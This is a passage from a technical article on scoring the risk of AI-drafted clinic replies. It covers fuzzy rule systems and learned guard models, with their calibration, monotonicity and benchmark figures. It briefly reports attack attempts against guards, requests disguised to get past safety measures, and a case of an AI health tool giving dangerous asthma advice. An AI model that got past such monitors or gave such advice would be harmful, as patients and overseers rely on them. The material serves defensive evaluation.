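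| "And" operator | Three of ten unsupported | Four of ten unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.55, second check | 0.62, second check |
| Product | 0.59, second check | 0.68, clinician |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.70, clinician | 0.90, clinician |

The doctors have no medical reason to prefer one operator, so the designer has to choose one for its mathematical behaviour. The designer then has to set thresholds to suit it, because a threshold that works with the product may not work with the minimum.

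### Rules that conclude with a fuzzy set

The Mamdani design is ten years older. In *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975, reprinted in 1999), Mamdani and Assilian turned a human operator's rules of thumb into an automatic controller for a model steam engine. The controller performed far better than they had expected.

For the clinic, a Mamdani system needs fuzzy sets for the risk score as well as for the signals. Let "low risk" be the triangle with corners at 0, 0 and 0.5, "medium risk" the triangle with corners at 0, 0.5 and 1, and "high risk" the triangle with corners at 0.5, 1 and 1. The low-low rule concludes "low risk", the high-high rule "high risk", and the two mixed rules "medium risk". Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2018), in *Mamdani Fuzzy Systems for Modelling and Simulation*, divide the calculation into four steps:

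1. Compute the firing strength *w* of each rule.
2. Cut off the top of each rule's output set at height *w*.
3. Lay the cut-off sets over one another and keep the highest value at each point.
4. Defuzzify, which means reducing the combined shape to one number, usually its centroid (centre of gravity).

If μᵢ is the output set of rule *i*, the combined shape is μ(*y*) = maxᵢ min(*w*ᵢ, μᵢ(*y*)), and the score is

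∫ *y* μ(*y*) d*y* / ∫ μ(*y*) d*y*.

Using the minimum for "and", the system cuts "low risk" at 0.25 and "high risk" at 0.5. Two rules conclude "medium risk", one at 0.25 and one at 0.5, and the third step keeps only the higher value. The weaker rule therefore has no effect on this draft's score, whereas in the Takagi-Sugeno version all four rules contribute. The combined shape has height 0.25 at the left edge, rises to 0.5 at *y* = 0.25 and stays there up to *y* = 1. Its centroid is 0.54, so the draft gets a second check.

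MathWorks' *Fuzzy Inference Process* describes five defuzzification methods, including the centroid. Another, the bisector, splits the area of the shape in half. The other three use only the points where the shape is highest, which run from 0.25 to 1 for this draft.

| Method | Score | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.54 | Second check |
| Bisector | 0.55 | Second check |
| Smallest of maximum | 0.25 | Release |
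| Middle of maximum | 0.625 | Second check |
| Largest of maximum | 1 | Clinician |

With the same rules and curves, the same draft can be released, sent for a second check or sent to a clinician, depending on which method converts the fuzzy output into a score. Designers often prefer the centroid because it changes continuously as the signals change. The smallest, middle and largest of the maximum can jump when a different rule becomes the strongest.

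MathWorks' *Mamdani and Sugeno Fuzzy Inference Systems* recommends the Mamdani design for rules from human experts, as in medical diagnosis, because its rules are easier to understand. It lists faster computation and easier optimisation among the advantages of the Takagi-Sugeno design. MathWorks' software can convert a Mamdani system to a Takagi-Sugeno one by replacing each output set with its centroid, which discards the set's shape. The converted system would score the clinic's draft 0.56 using the minimum, close to the original 0.54.

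### Scores that the centroid cannot reach

The centroid of a triangle is the average of its corners. For "high risk" that is (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.83, and for "low risk" it is 0.17. The clinic's Mamdani scores therefore always lie between 0.17 and 0.83, even though the scale runs from 0 to 1. If the clinic set the pipeline to block drafts that scored 0.9 or more, it would never block anything, and it would do so without raising an error. Likewise, in MathWorks' standard example, a system that recommends restaurant tips, the output sets cover 0% to 30%, but the recommended tip is always between 5% and 25%.

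One remedy is to extend the outer triangles beyond the scale. If "high risk" has corners at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, its centroid is 1, and a mirror-image "low risk" has its centroid at 0. Rules with constant conclusions avoid the problem of hidden centroids, but they also limit the score. The doctors' four rules, for example, can't produce a score below 0.1 or above 0.9. With any design, a team should compute the lowest and highest possible scores before setting thresholds.

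The centroid can also contradict the wording of a rule. Izquierdo and Izquierdo consider a system with one rule, "if *X* is large, then *Y* is not about five", with *Y* on a scale from 0 to 10. Membership in the set "not about five" is high at both ends and lowest in the middle, so the centroid is five, the value the rule most clearly excludes. Similarly, when some of a risk scorer's rules indicate very low risk and others very high, the centroid can fall in the middle even though no rule indicated medium risk.

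Izquierdo and Izquierdo conclude that Mamdani systems approximate functions well but do not draw the logical consequences of their rules. The clinic therefore can't tell what score a draft will get just by reading a rule. Someone has to compute the scores for a range of drafts and check whether the doctors agree with the results.

### Weak evidence and missing rules

A Takagi-Sugeno system divides the weighted sum of its rule outputs by the total firing strength. If every firing strength shrinks to a twentieth of its value, the numerator and denominator shrink equally and the score stays the same. The system therefore may not give a cautious score when its rules barely apply.

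A Mamdani system behaves similarly. If "medium risk" is the only conclusion, its centroid is 0.5 whether the rule fires at 0.05 or at 1, because cutting the top off a symmetric triangle does not move its centre. Vo and Detyniecki show this constant output for a single-rule system in *Towards Smooth Monotonicity in Fuzzy Inference System*. The clinic's "low risk" triangle is not symmetric, so its centroid moves a little, from 0.17 at full strength to 0.24 at a strength of 0.05. Both are below the release threshold of 0.35, so a draft that barely met the conditions for low risk, and met no others, would go straight to the patient.

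With the minimum or the product, the clinic's four rules avoid this problem. Because "low" is one minus "high", each signal has a term with a degree of at least 0.5, so some rule fires at a strength of at least 0.5 with the minimum or 0.25 with the product. Larger rule bases often have gaps. *Allo-Self-RAG* (Hosseini and Eftekhari, 2026) describes a Mamdani system that scores passages a language model has retrieved as evidence for an answer. Its four signals, each between 0 and 1, are an external model's rating of the passage's relevance and the language model's own ratings of the passage's relevance, support for the answer and usefulness. Nine rules combine the terms "low", "medium" and "high" for these signals, and a higher score means better evidence.

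The centroid can give nearly the same score whether a rule fires weakly or fully, although Hosseini and Eftekhari write that the output stays "correspondingly conservative" when the rules fire weakly. For example, the language model might rate a passage as irrelevant but as fully supporting a useful answer, while the external model rates it as highly relevant. These conflicting ratings call for caution, but the only rule that can fire is "if support is high and utility is medium, then the evaluation is good". If the utility is mostly high but still "medium" to degree 0.05, this rule fires at 0.05 and the passage gets roughly the score it would get if the rule fired fully. A simple safeguard is to record the strongest firing strength with each score and send the output to a person when that strength is too low.

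If no rule fires, the score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. According to MathWorks' *evalfisOptions*, the software by default issues a warning and returns the middle of the output range. For the clinic that would be 0.5, which triggers a second check. In a pipeline that released everything below 0.6, the same default would release every draft the rules don't cover. The engineer can make the software report an error instead, and the pipeline can then send the draft to a clinician.

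Even a complete set of rules can leave the score undefined. A draft with *h* = 4 and *u* = 0.3 belongs to all four terms to degree 0.5. If the clinic used the Łukasiewicz operator, each rule's firing strength would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so no rule would fire.

### Rule explosion

A rule base that covers every combination of *n* signals with *t* terms each needs *t*ⁿ rules. The clinic has two signals with two terms each, so it needs four rules. Four signals with three terms each would need 81, and six would need 729. *Additive Fuzzy Systems* (2018) calls this growth "exponential rule explosion". Individual scores also become harder to trace, because if each value can belong to two neighbouring terms, up to 16 of the 81 rules fire for a single draft. The doctors would have to agree on 81 conclusions, many for combinations they have rarely or never seen.

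Designers can reduce the number of rules by leaving signals out of some of them. Hosseini and Eftekhari need only nine rules, partly because three of them have a single condition. Low utility makes the evaluation "marginal", while low support or low external relevance makes it "poor". Those three rules cover 57 of the 81 combinations, the other six cover a further 15, and the remaining nine combinations match no rule. In one of these nine, the language model rates the passage's relevance as medium and the other three signals are high. Because the curves overlap, a neighbouring rule will often fire in these gaps, but it may fire weakly and still determine the score, as the conflicting-passage example showed.

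Combining signals in stages also reduces the number of rules. A first group of nine rules could merge two signals into an intermediate risk level, a second group of nine could add the third signal, and a third group of nine could add the fourth. That makes 27 rules instead of 81. However, some rules then use the conclusions of others, and Elkan thought fuzzy controllers worked so well partly because they had no such chains.

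Dyoub and Lisi list four structural errors in rule bases: missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. A redundant rule that duplicates another has no effect in a Mamdani system that keeps the highest value at each point, but it counts twice in a Takagi-Sugeno system. If someone accidentally entered the clinic's high-high rule a second time, the draft's score, calculated with the product, would rise from 0.5875 to 0.67, and the draft would go to a clinician instead of to a second check. Contradictory rules are also easy to overlook in a Takagi-Sugeno system, because it averages their conclusions without reporting a conflict.

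### When more risk must not mean a lower score

The risk score should be monotonic, meaning that it should not fall when a draft gains an unsupported claim and nothing else changes. A scorer without this property is hard to defend to a clinician, and it may release a draft because an added unsupported claim lowered the draft's score.

With the clinic's Takagi-Sugeno rules and the product, raising *h* or *u* never lowers the score. At *u* = 0.3, the score would be 0.25 if the consequence were fully low and 0.7 if it were fully high. In general, it is (1 − *m*) × 0.25 + *m* × 0.7, where *m* is the degree of "high consequence". The draft's *m* of 0.75 gives 0.5875, as before. Raising *h* never lowers *m*, and a larger *m* moves the score towards 0.7, so the score can only rise or stay the same. The argument works for any *u* because each conclusion for a high consequence is at least as large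 as the matching conclusion for a low one. It also works with *h* and *u* swapped.

The proof depends on four conditions. The curves must be in order, so that "high" never becomes less true as the signal rises. Changing a term from low to high must never lower the conclusion. Every combination must have a rule. The firing strengths must add up to the same total for every draft, which the product ensures here but the minimum does not.

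The minimum happens to be safe with the clinic's present conclusions, but a reasonable change can make it unsafe. Suppose the doctors decide that the consequence matters far more than the unsupported share, and change the four conclusions from 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, which are still in the right order. Now take a draft with *h* = 5.2 and ten claims.

| "And" operator | One of ten unsupported | Two of ten unsupported |
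|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.66, clinician | 0.63, second check |
| Product | 0.66, clinician | 0.69, clinician |

With the minimum, adding a second unsupported claim means the draft no longer goes to the clinician. Two more rules now fire, one with a conclusion of 0.2 and a strength of 0.2, the other with a conclusion of 0.9 and a strength of 0.25. Their weighted average is 0.59, which is below the old score, and the strengths of the other two rules hardly change, so the overall score falls.

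Kerk, Tay and Lim (2019) treat it as known that a consistent, complete and monotone rule base can always yield a monotone zero-order Takagi-Sugeno system, but they add that rule bases in practice often don't meet these requirements. *Designing Monotone Takagi-Sugeno-Kang Fuzzy Inference Systems with New Joint Sufficient Conditions* (Kerk, Jong and colleagues, 2024) gives sufficient conditions for monotonicity in systems that use the product. According to the paper, these conditions are not enough on their own for systems that use the minimum.

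In Mamdani systems, ordered terms and ordered rules do not guarantee a monotone score, as Van Broekhoven and De Baets (2009) show in *Only Smooth Rule Bases Can Generate Monotone Mamdani–Assilian Models*. For systems with more than one signal, they advise using the product and a smooth rule base, in which neighbouring rules have the same conclusion or adjacent ones. A jump from "low risk" straight to "high risk" between neighbouring rules would not be smooth. With two signals, these choices guarantee monotonicity for any set of output terms that forms a proper partition of the scale. With three, their proof also requires triangular or trapezoidal output sets of identical shape.

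A monotonic score can stay flat as a signal rises. "High consequence" reaches degree 1 at *h* = 6, and "high unsupported share" reaches it at *u* = 0.5, so the clinic gives the same score of 0.9 to a draft at those values and to one with *h* = 10 and no supported claims. Vo and Detyniecki found such plateaus in Mamdani systems wherever only one rule applied. They propose a different inference method in which a signal above the peak of a term produces a conclusion above the peak of the output set. In their tests, the scores rose smoothly where the Mamdani scores were flat. The method excludes flat-topped sets, so the clinic would have to redraw its "high" curves to use it.

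A clinic can also test for monotonicity directly. With two signals, an engineer can compute the score on a 101 by 101 grid and check whether raising a signal ever lowers the score. This takes a moment and should be part of every change to the rules. With six signals, the full grid would have about a trillion points, so the engineer would have to rely on a proof or a random sample.

### Why a veto rule must stand outside the average

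Some outputs should go to a person regardless of the other signals. A veto rule is an all-or-nothing rule that fixes the route for these outputs, such as "if a draft tells a patient to stop a prescribed medicine, send it to a clinician".

Suppose a patient writes to move an appointment and mentions having a tooth removed that week. Rescheduling requests have *h* = 3. The draft reply confirms the new time and tells the patient to stop taking a blood thinner before the extraction. An out-of-date entry in the record supports that advice, so *u* is 0. The clinic's rules give the draft a score of 0.2, and the pipeline releases it.

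The clinic might try to prevent this by adding the veto as a fifth rule with a conclusion of 1. The rule would fire at full strength, but the system would average it with the others, giving a score of (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6. A model would then check the draft a second time, against the same out-of-date record. Giving the veto rule a weight of 1.6 would raise every such draft to at least 0.65 with the present rules and the product. But if someone later added a rule with a conclusion of 0.1 that also fired fully, the score could fall to 0.5 again.

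In a Mamdani system, a strict rule can disappear completely. Izquierdo and Izquierdo give an example with two rules:

- If *X* is approximately less than three, then *Y* is greater than five.
- If *X* is approximately less than two, then *Y* is about nine.

When *X* is 1, both conditions hold fully, and a person reading the rules would expect an answer of nine, but the system returns 7.47. The set "about nine" lies entirely inside the set "greater than five", so keeping the highest membership value at each point reproduces the broader set and loses the narrower one. A strict rule for a dangerous special case may therefore have no effect when a team adds it to a broad existing rule.

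Hosseini and Eftekhari acknowledge that their rule for low external relevance is not a hard veto, because the centroid combines its output with those of the other rules. In one of their examples, a passage has an external relevance of 0.3, and the rule that rates it "poor" fires at full strength. A rule that rates it "good" also fires at full strength because the language model's own ratings are favourable, and the final score is 0.33. That may be low enough for ranking passages, where a better one can take its place, but a safety rule has to work whatever the other rules output.

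The pipeline should therefore check veto rules separately from the score and take the more cautious of the two resulting routes. The scorer can then change without weakening the veto. However, a veto can add to clinicians' work. If 1% of 100,000 drafts mentioned stopping a medicine, the veto would send clinicians up to 1,000 more drafts, or up to 50 hours of reading at three minutes each. The veto also depends on a program that recognises such advice, and any wording the program misses goes to the scorer as usual.

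### The sharp cut comes back at the threshold

The thresholds on the final score bring back the sharp cut-off that the membership functions removed from the signals. With the product and the original four conclusions, we can calculate the smallest *h* at which a draft reaches 0.65 and goes to a clinician.

| Unsupported share *u* | Smallest *h* that goes to a clinician |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | None |
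| 0.25 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 5.56 |
| 0.4 | 4.74 |
| 0.5 or more | 4.0 |

At *u* = 0.3, a draft with *h* = 5.5 gets a second check and one with *h* = 5.6 goes to a clinician. The fuzzy rules make the cut-off for *h* depend on *u*. This improves on a fixed cut-off for each signal, because a person should read a draft with many unsupported claims even when its potential for harm is lower. A table could define the same boundary without fuzzy sets.

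However a pipeline combines its signals, if they vary continuously and it has to choose one of three routes, a small change in the signals must switch the route at some point, unless the route is always the same. Dyoub and Lisi use a second set of fuzzy rules to link the risk level to actions, but a system that can take only one action still has to switch between actions somewhere. Hosseini and Eftekhari criticise an earlier system for treating relevance scores of 0.49 and 0.51 as categorically different, but their own system routes by fixed thresholds. It gives the best passage's answer directly if that passage leads the second by more than 0.15 and the two candidate answers have a similarity above 0.85. Otherwise, the language model writes a new answer from both passages.

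The clinic can at least examine what its cut-offs imply. Under the first row of the table, a draft with support for at least 80% of its claims never goes to a clinician, however serious an error would be. A reply like the ones ChatGPT Health gave in the asthma case, with accurate facts and a dangerous conclusion, could have *h* = 10 and *u* = 0. It would score 0.5 and get only the automatic second check, which compares facts with the record and would probably pass it. To stop such a reply, the clinic could add a veto for possible emergencies. It could also raise the conclusion of the rule for high consequence and low unsupported share from 0.5 to 0.65, but then every draft with *h* of 6 or more would go to a clinician, however well the record supported it.

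## Learned risk classifiers and what their scores mean

The clinic's four rules use only *h* and *u*, so they cannot distinguish a sound, well-supported draft from one that draws a dangerous conclusion from correct facts. A learned risk classifier can take the draft's text as input. If doctors label enough drafts, the classifier may learn patterns that nobody has written a rule for.

Developers call classifiers that screen a language model's inputs or outputs "guard models" or "guardrails". Most published guards detect breaches of a content policy, such as hate speech or advice on making weapons. A reply that tells a patient with severe asthma to see a doctor tomorrow could be dangerous without breaching such a policy, so a clinic would have to train or adapt a guard with its own labelled drafts.

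### Text classifiers and embeddings

The simplest learned scorers start from an embedding, a list of numbers *x* that a pretrained model computes from a text, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The scorer multiplies each number by a fitted weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

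Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, which is −ln(*p*) for a harmful example that scores *p* and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. The penalty for a harmful example is 0.11 if it scores 0.9 and 2.30 if it scores 0.1. If the classifier cannot distinguish between the drafts in a group, and 20% of them are harmful, their average penalty is lowest when they all score 0.2. Training therefore pushes the score towards the frequency of harm in the training data. Nothing in the design of a membership function pushes its output towards that frequency. The frequency of harm in the clinic's inbox may be quite different.

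Another option is to fine-tune a whole text model, which means continuing its training on labelled examples. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes guards based on BERT, a small text model, as fast but limited when the context is complex or someone has disguised the wording.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, an embedding-based guard trained on 123,093 public examples of text and images. It has six fitted reference lists instead of one list of weights, with two for safe content and four for harmful content. It measures the similarity of an embedding to each reference on a scale from −1 to 1, divides by 0.2, takes the exponential and averages the results within each group. The score is *H*/(*H* + *S*), where *H* is the harmful average and *S* is the safe average. A draft with similarities of 0.6 and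 0.2 to the safe references and 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to the harmful ones has *S* = 11.4 and *H* = 5.0, so it scores 0.30.

Na compared ResponseGuard with a larger guard that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, using F1, a common summary of accuracy. If *P* is the share of alarms that are real and *R* is the share of harmful items that the guard flags (its recall), F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). On models' replies, ResponseGuard scored 77.3 and the reasoning guard 76.6, and ResponseGuard took about a 150th of the time. On users' requests, the reasoning guard scored higher, 78.7 to 75.9, mostly because of images. A clinic that screens replies and handles only text would need another reason to accept the slower guard, such as written reasoning that helps reviewers.

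### Language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe"

Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and many other guards are language models whose developers fine-tuned them on labelled conversations to write a one-word verdict. Before writing a word, a language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every word it could write next. The softmax formula described earlier turns the logits of the two possible verdicts into the risk score:

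score = exp(*z*_unsafe) / (exp(*z*_unsafe) + exp(*z*_safe)).

A difference of 2 between the logits in favour of "unsafe" gives 0.88, and a difference of 6 gives 0.998.

This score can reflect things other than the text under review. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of Llama Guard on replies that consisted of a single space (*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*). Llama Guard 3 gave these empty replies an average 63% probability of being safe after safe requests, but only 16% after unsafe ones. A guard with this flaw might block a good answer to a patient who asks about an overdose, simply because of the question.

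Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, attribute such shortcuts to training on a single verdict word. Their LLaDA-Guard instead hides some of the words in a reply and measures how well a language model can fill them in, once given the label "safe" and once given "unsafe". The score rises if the words are easier to predict under "unsafe". They trained it on 40,000 examples from two public datasets, and it had the best average rank on seven benchmarks outside its training data. Each verdict takes several passes through a model with 8 billion parameters, because LLaDA-Guard has to test both labels with different words hidden.

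### Probes on internal activations

While a language model generates text, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights fitted to labelled examples. Other designs apply rules that people can read to features of the activations.

Probes need very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. However, a clinic that rents its language model through an online service usually can't access the activations.

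Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built guards against attempts to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained the guards on synthetic conversations based on a "constitution", a written description of what the model may and may not discuss. Each conversation has a single label, but the probe must produce a score at every token. If training applied the label "harmful" to every token equally, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. The team therefore averages the score over 16 tokens and gives the most weight in training to the places where this average is highest.

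In the final system, the probe screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with this classifier's scores than another text classifier's did, which helps explain why the combination works well.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
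|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The costs, including the 3.5% figure, are relative to the cost of the previous guard, not the cost of running the guarded model. The last row is based on about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, which revealed one serious vulnerability.

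A refusal rate of 0.05% means 50 stopped conversations in 100,000, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. The clinic's example scorer wrongly stopped 1,998 drafts in 100,000. The clinic should not expect Anthropic's rate, though, because wrong doses are harder to tell from right ones than requests for help with a nerve agent are from ordinary conversation. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so a probe used on medical text may flag too many harmless drafts. The vulnerability figures measure resistance to deliberate attack, not how many accidental errors a similar guard would miss.

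### Models that read a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier infers the policy behind its labels from thousands of examples, without being given the policy itself, so changing the policy requires retraining. By contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and a text as input and outputs its reasoning and a conclusion. If the clinic decided that any advice to stop a prescribed medicine needed review, it could add a sentence to the policy and use it immediately. The output is a category with reasons, so developers who need a numerical risk score must prompt the model for risk levels and assign numbers to them.

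OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models received several policies at once and a text counted as correct only if the model was right about every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's general model gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. This standard is strict enough that a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would be correct on only 47% of texts.

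OpenAI states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard model, which can be slow and expensive to run. It reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing in some launches. To limit that computing, the company uses small classifiers to select which content its internal reasoning tool reviews.

Some of these guards also seem not to follow the policy they are given. *DynaGuard* (2025) presents guards trained to apply user-written rules. The largest, DynaGuard-8B, beat GPT-4o-mini even without written reasoning. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested DynaGuard-8B on texts that broke a rule, then deleted only that rule from the policy. The correct verdict was now "safe", but the model switched to it for just 36% of the texts. The general model Qwen3-4B switched for 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first.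 Changing the order of the rules cut DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. A clinic that edits its policy should therefore test whether the verdicts change as intended.

Li and colleagues trained their own guard model on examples with varied lists of rules. The model compresses its reasoning into ten internal steps and outputs the rule that a text breaks, which gives a reviewer something specific to check. It averaged 84.5% accuracy and ran about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with written reasoning.

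Long policies are also hard to apply. On the benchmark in *SafePyramid* (2026), the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 23.6% when it received a whole policy and 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time. GPT-5.5, the best model tested on whole policies, scored only 54.2%. Checking each rule separately helps, but a policy with 20 rules then needs 20 checks per draft.

### Results by domain

A guard that recognises general harms may fail on a specialised policy. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards against rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains. Language models wrote texts that broke each rule, along with safe texts on the same topics. The table gives F1 scores for five of the guards.

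| Guard | Social messaging | EU AI Act | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 47.8 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

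Llama Guard 4 did well on cybersecurity but detected only 3.8% of EU AI Act violations. The older Llama Guard 2 detected 53.4%, so a newer version is not always better in a particular domain.

Even the better scores should be compared with those of a guard that flags every text. If half of the texts break a rule, such a guard has *P* = 0.5 and *R* = 1, which gives an F1 of 67. Kang and colleagues aimed for a balanced set, and by this standard the best guard on the EU AI Act, at 67.9, barely beat the baseline. Medicine is not among the eight domains, so a clinic cannot use this table to choose a guard and would have to test the candidates on its own drafts.

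### Calibration and its repair

The usual measure of calibration for guards is the expected calibration error. A guard's confidence is its score if it predicts "unsafe", and one minus its score if it predicts "safe". The tester sorts predictions into bands of similar confidence, finds the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its band. For example, suppose one band has 600 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, of which 80% are correct, and the only other band has 400 predictions with an average confidence of 70%, of which 65% are correct. The error is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 5% = 11%.

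Liu and colleagues measured the calibration error of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average error was 14.4% on users' requests and 11.4% on models' replies. Several guards made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. Even a guard that classified well could be poorly calibrated. On requests disguised to get past safety measures, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 but a calibration error of 34.9%.

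Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer models still have the problem. Lek and colleagues report an error of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard, which bases its score on all the words in a reply.

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a constant *T* fitted to labelled examples. With *T* = 2, a logit difference of 4 becomes 2, and the score drops from 0.98 to 0.88. Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot fix a guard's poor ranking of drafts. Contextual calibration, which needs no labels, runs the guard on a blank text, divides each verdict's probability by the probability that verdict received for the blank, and rescales the two results to sum to 1. The original Llama Guard gave a blank request a 75.5% probability of being safe, so this correction would raise a request's risk score from 0.40 to 0.67.

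Neither repair worked in every case in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Temperature scaling cut Llama Guard's average error on replies from 22.7% to 19.4%, but raised that of another guard, MD-Judge, from 11.4% to 14.5%. Contextual calibration improved most guards on requests but raised WildGuard's error from 14.4% to 24.1%. The team fitted each temperature on a single benchmark and applied it to all the others, which probably limited the gains.

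Developers can also calibrate a classifier during training. *UniGuard* (2026) adds a calibration term to the training penalty and tests the guard in a pipeline that decides confident cases automatically and sends the rest to a person or a stronger model. Without the extra term, the guard had a high F1 on the cases it decided, but only because it decided far fewer cases. A clinic that compares scorers by their accuracy on automatic decisions should therefore also count how many drafts each one sends for review.

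A low calibration error does not make a scorer useful. If one draft in a thousand is harmful, a scorer that gives every draft a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not distinguish harmful drafts from harmless ones.

A classifier calibrated on a balanced test can also be miscalibrated for an inbox where harm is rare. LLaDA-Guard's formula for turning its score into a probability assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Under that assumption, a score of 0.95 means the text is 19 times as likely to come from the unsafe group as from the safe one. If only one draft in a thousand is harmful, the odds that a draft with this score is harmful are 19 × 1/999, which is a probability of about 1.9%.

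The same arithmetic can set a threshold. In the earlier example, a miss cost 500 times as much as a review, which implied a threshold of 0.002 on the probability of harm. With a base rate of 0.001, a draft reaches that probability when its score, calibrated on balanced data, is about 0.67. A learned score is therefore easier to connect to costs than a fuzzy score, as long as the clinic knows its base rate and the two groups of drafts resemble those in the calibration data.

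### FlexGuard's score from 0 to 100

A guard trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels reflects how strict the labelers were. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, tested what happens when that strictness changes. They sorted 4,000 requests and replies into five levels of severity: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. Their strict policy counts only benign texts as safe, the moderate policy also allows low severity, and the loose policy allows moderate severity as well. For each policy, they fitted a threshold for the guards that produce scores and gave GPT-5 matching written instructions.

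FlexGuard is a language model with 8 billion parameters that writes a rationale and a risk score from 0 to 100. Each severity level covers 20 points, so thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 correspond to the strict, moderate and loose policies. The training data had only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, so a stronger language model scored each example using written criteria. Its developers then compressed the scores of safe examples into 0 to 40 and those of unsafe examples into 40 to 100. A raw score of 70 became 28 if the original label was "safe" and 82 if it was "unsafe". FlexGuard was first trained on these scores and rationales, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct risk categories and scores close to the targets.

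The table gives F1 scores, using the version of FlexGuard with fitted thresholds. The last row is calculated from the make-up of the test, where half the texts are benign and the rest are split equally among the other levels.

| Guard | Requests: strict | Moderate | Loose | Replies: strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
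| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Qwen3Guard's F1 on requests falls by 16 points between the strict and loose policies, which the paper gives as a relative drop of 19.2%. Some of that drop occurs because the share of unsafe texts falls from 50% to 25%. That change alone would lower F1 from 82 to 71 for a guard that always caught 80% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones. Comparing guards under the same policy is fairer. FlexGuard leads Qwen3Guard by 11 points on requests under the loose policy, but by only 1.5 on replies under the moderate one. WildGuard's scores on replies under the strict and moderate policies match, to two decimal places, those of a guard that flags everything, so WildGuard probably flagged every reply at its fitted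 thresholds.

The paper's text gives FlexGuard's advantage over GPT-5 on replies as 9.64%, but the averages in its table are 80.29 and 77.43, a difference of 2.9 points, or 3.7%.

A version trained only on the safe and unsafe labels averaged 64.3 on requests. Replacing the labels with random scores, low for safe texts and high for unsafe ones, gave 64.6, while the full method reached 81.8. A continuous scale therefore added almost nothing unless its scores reflected severity. Fuzzy terms applied to a single probability have a similar weakness.

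Ding and colleagues call the score "calibrated", meaning that it agrees with the labels and the severity scale. A score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of harm. For the clinic, such a score would be closer to *h* than to a probability, so the clinic would still need evidence about how likely a draft is to be wrong. The severity scores are also limited by the accuracy of the model that supplied them. Before the adjustment, that model agreed with human annotators on 69.9% of requests and 63.2% of replies.

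### Limits on any guard

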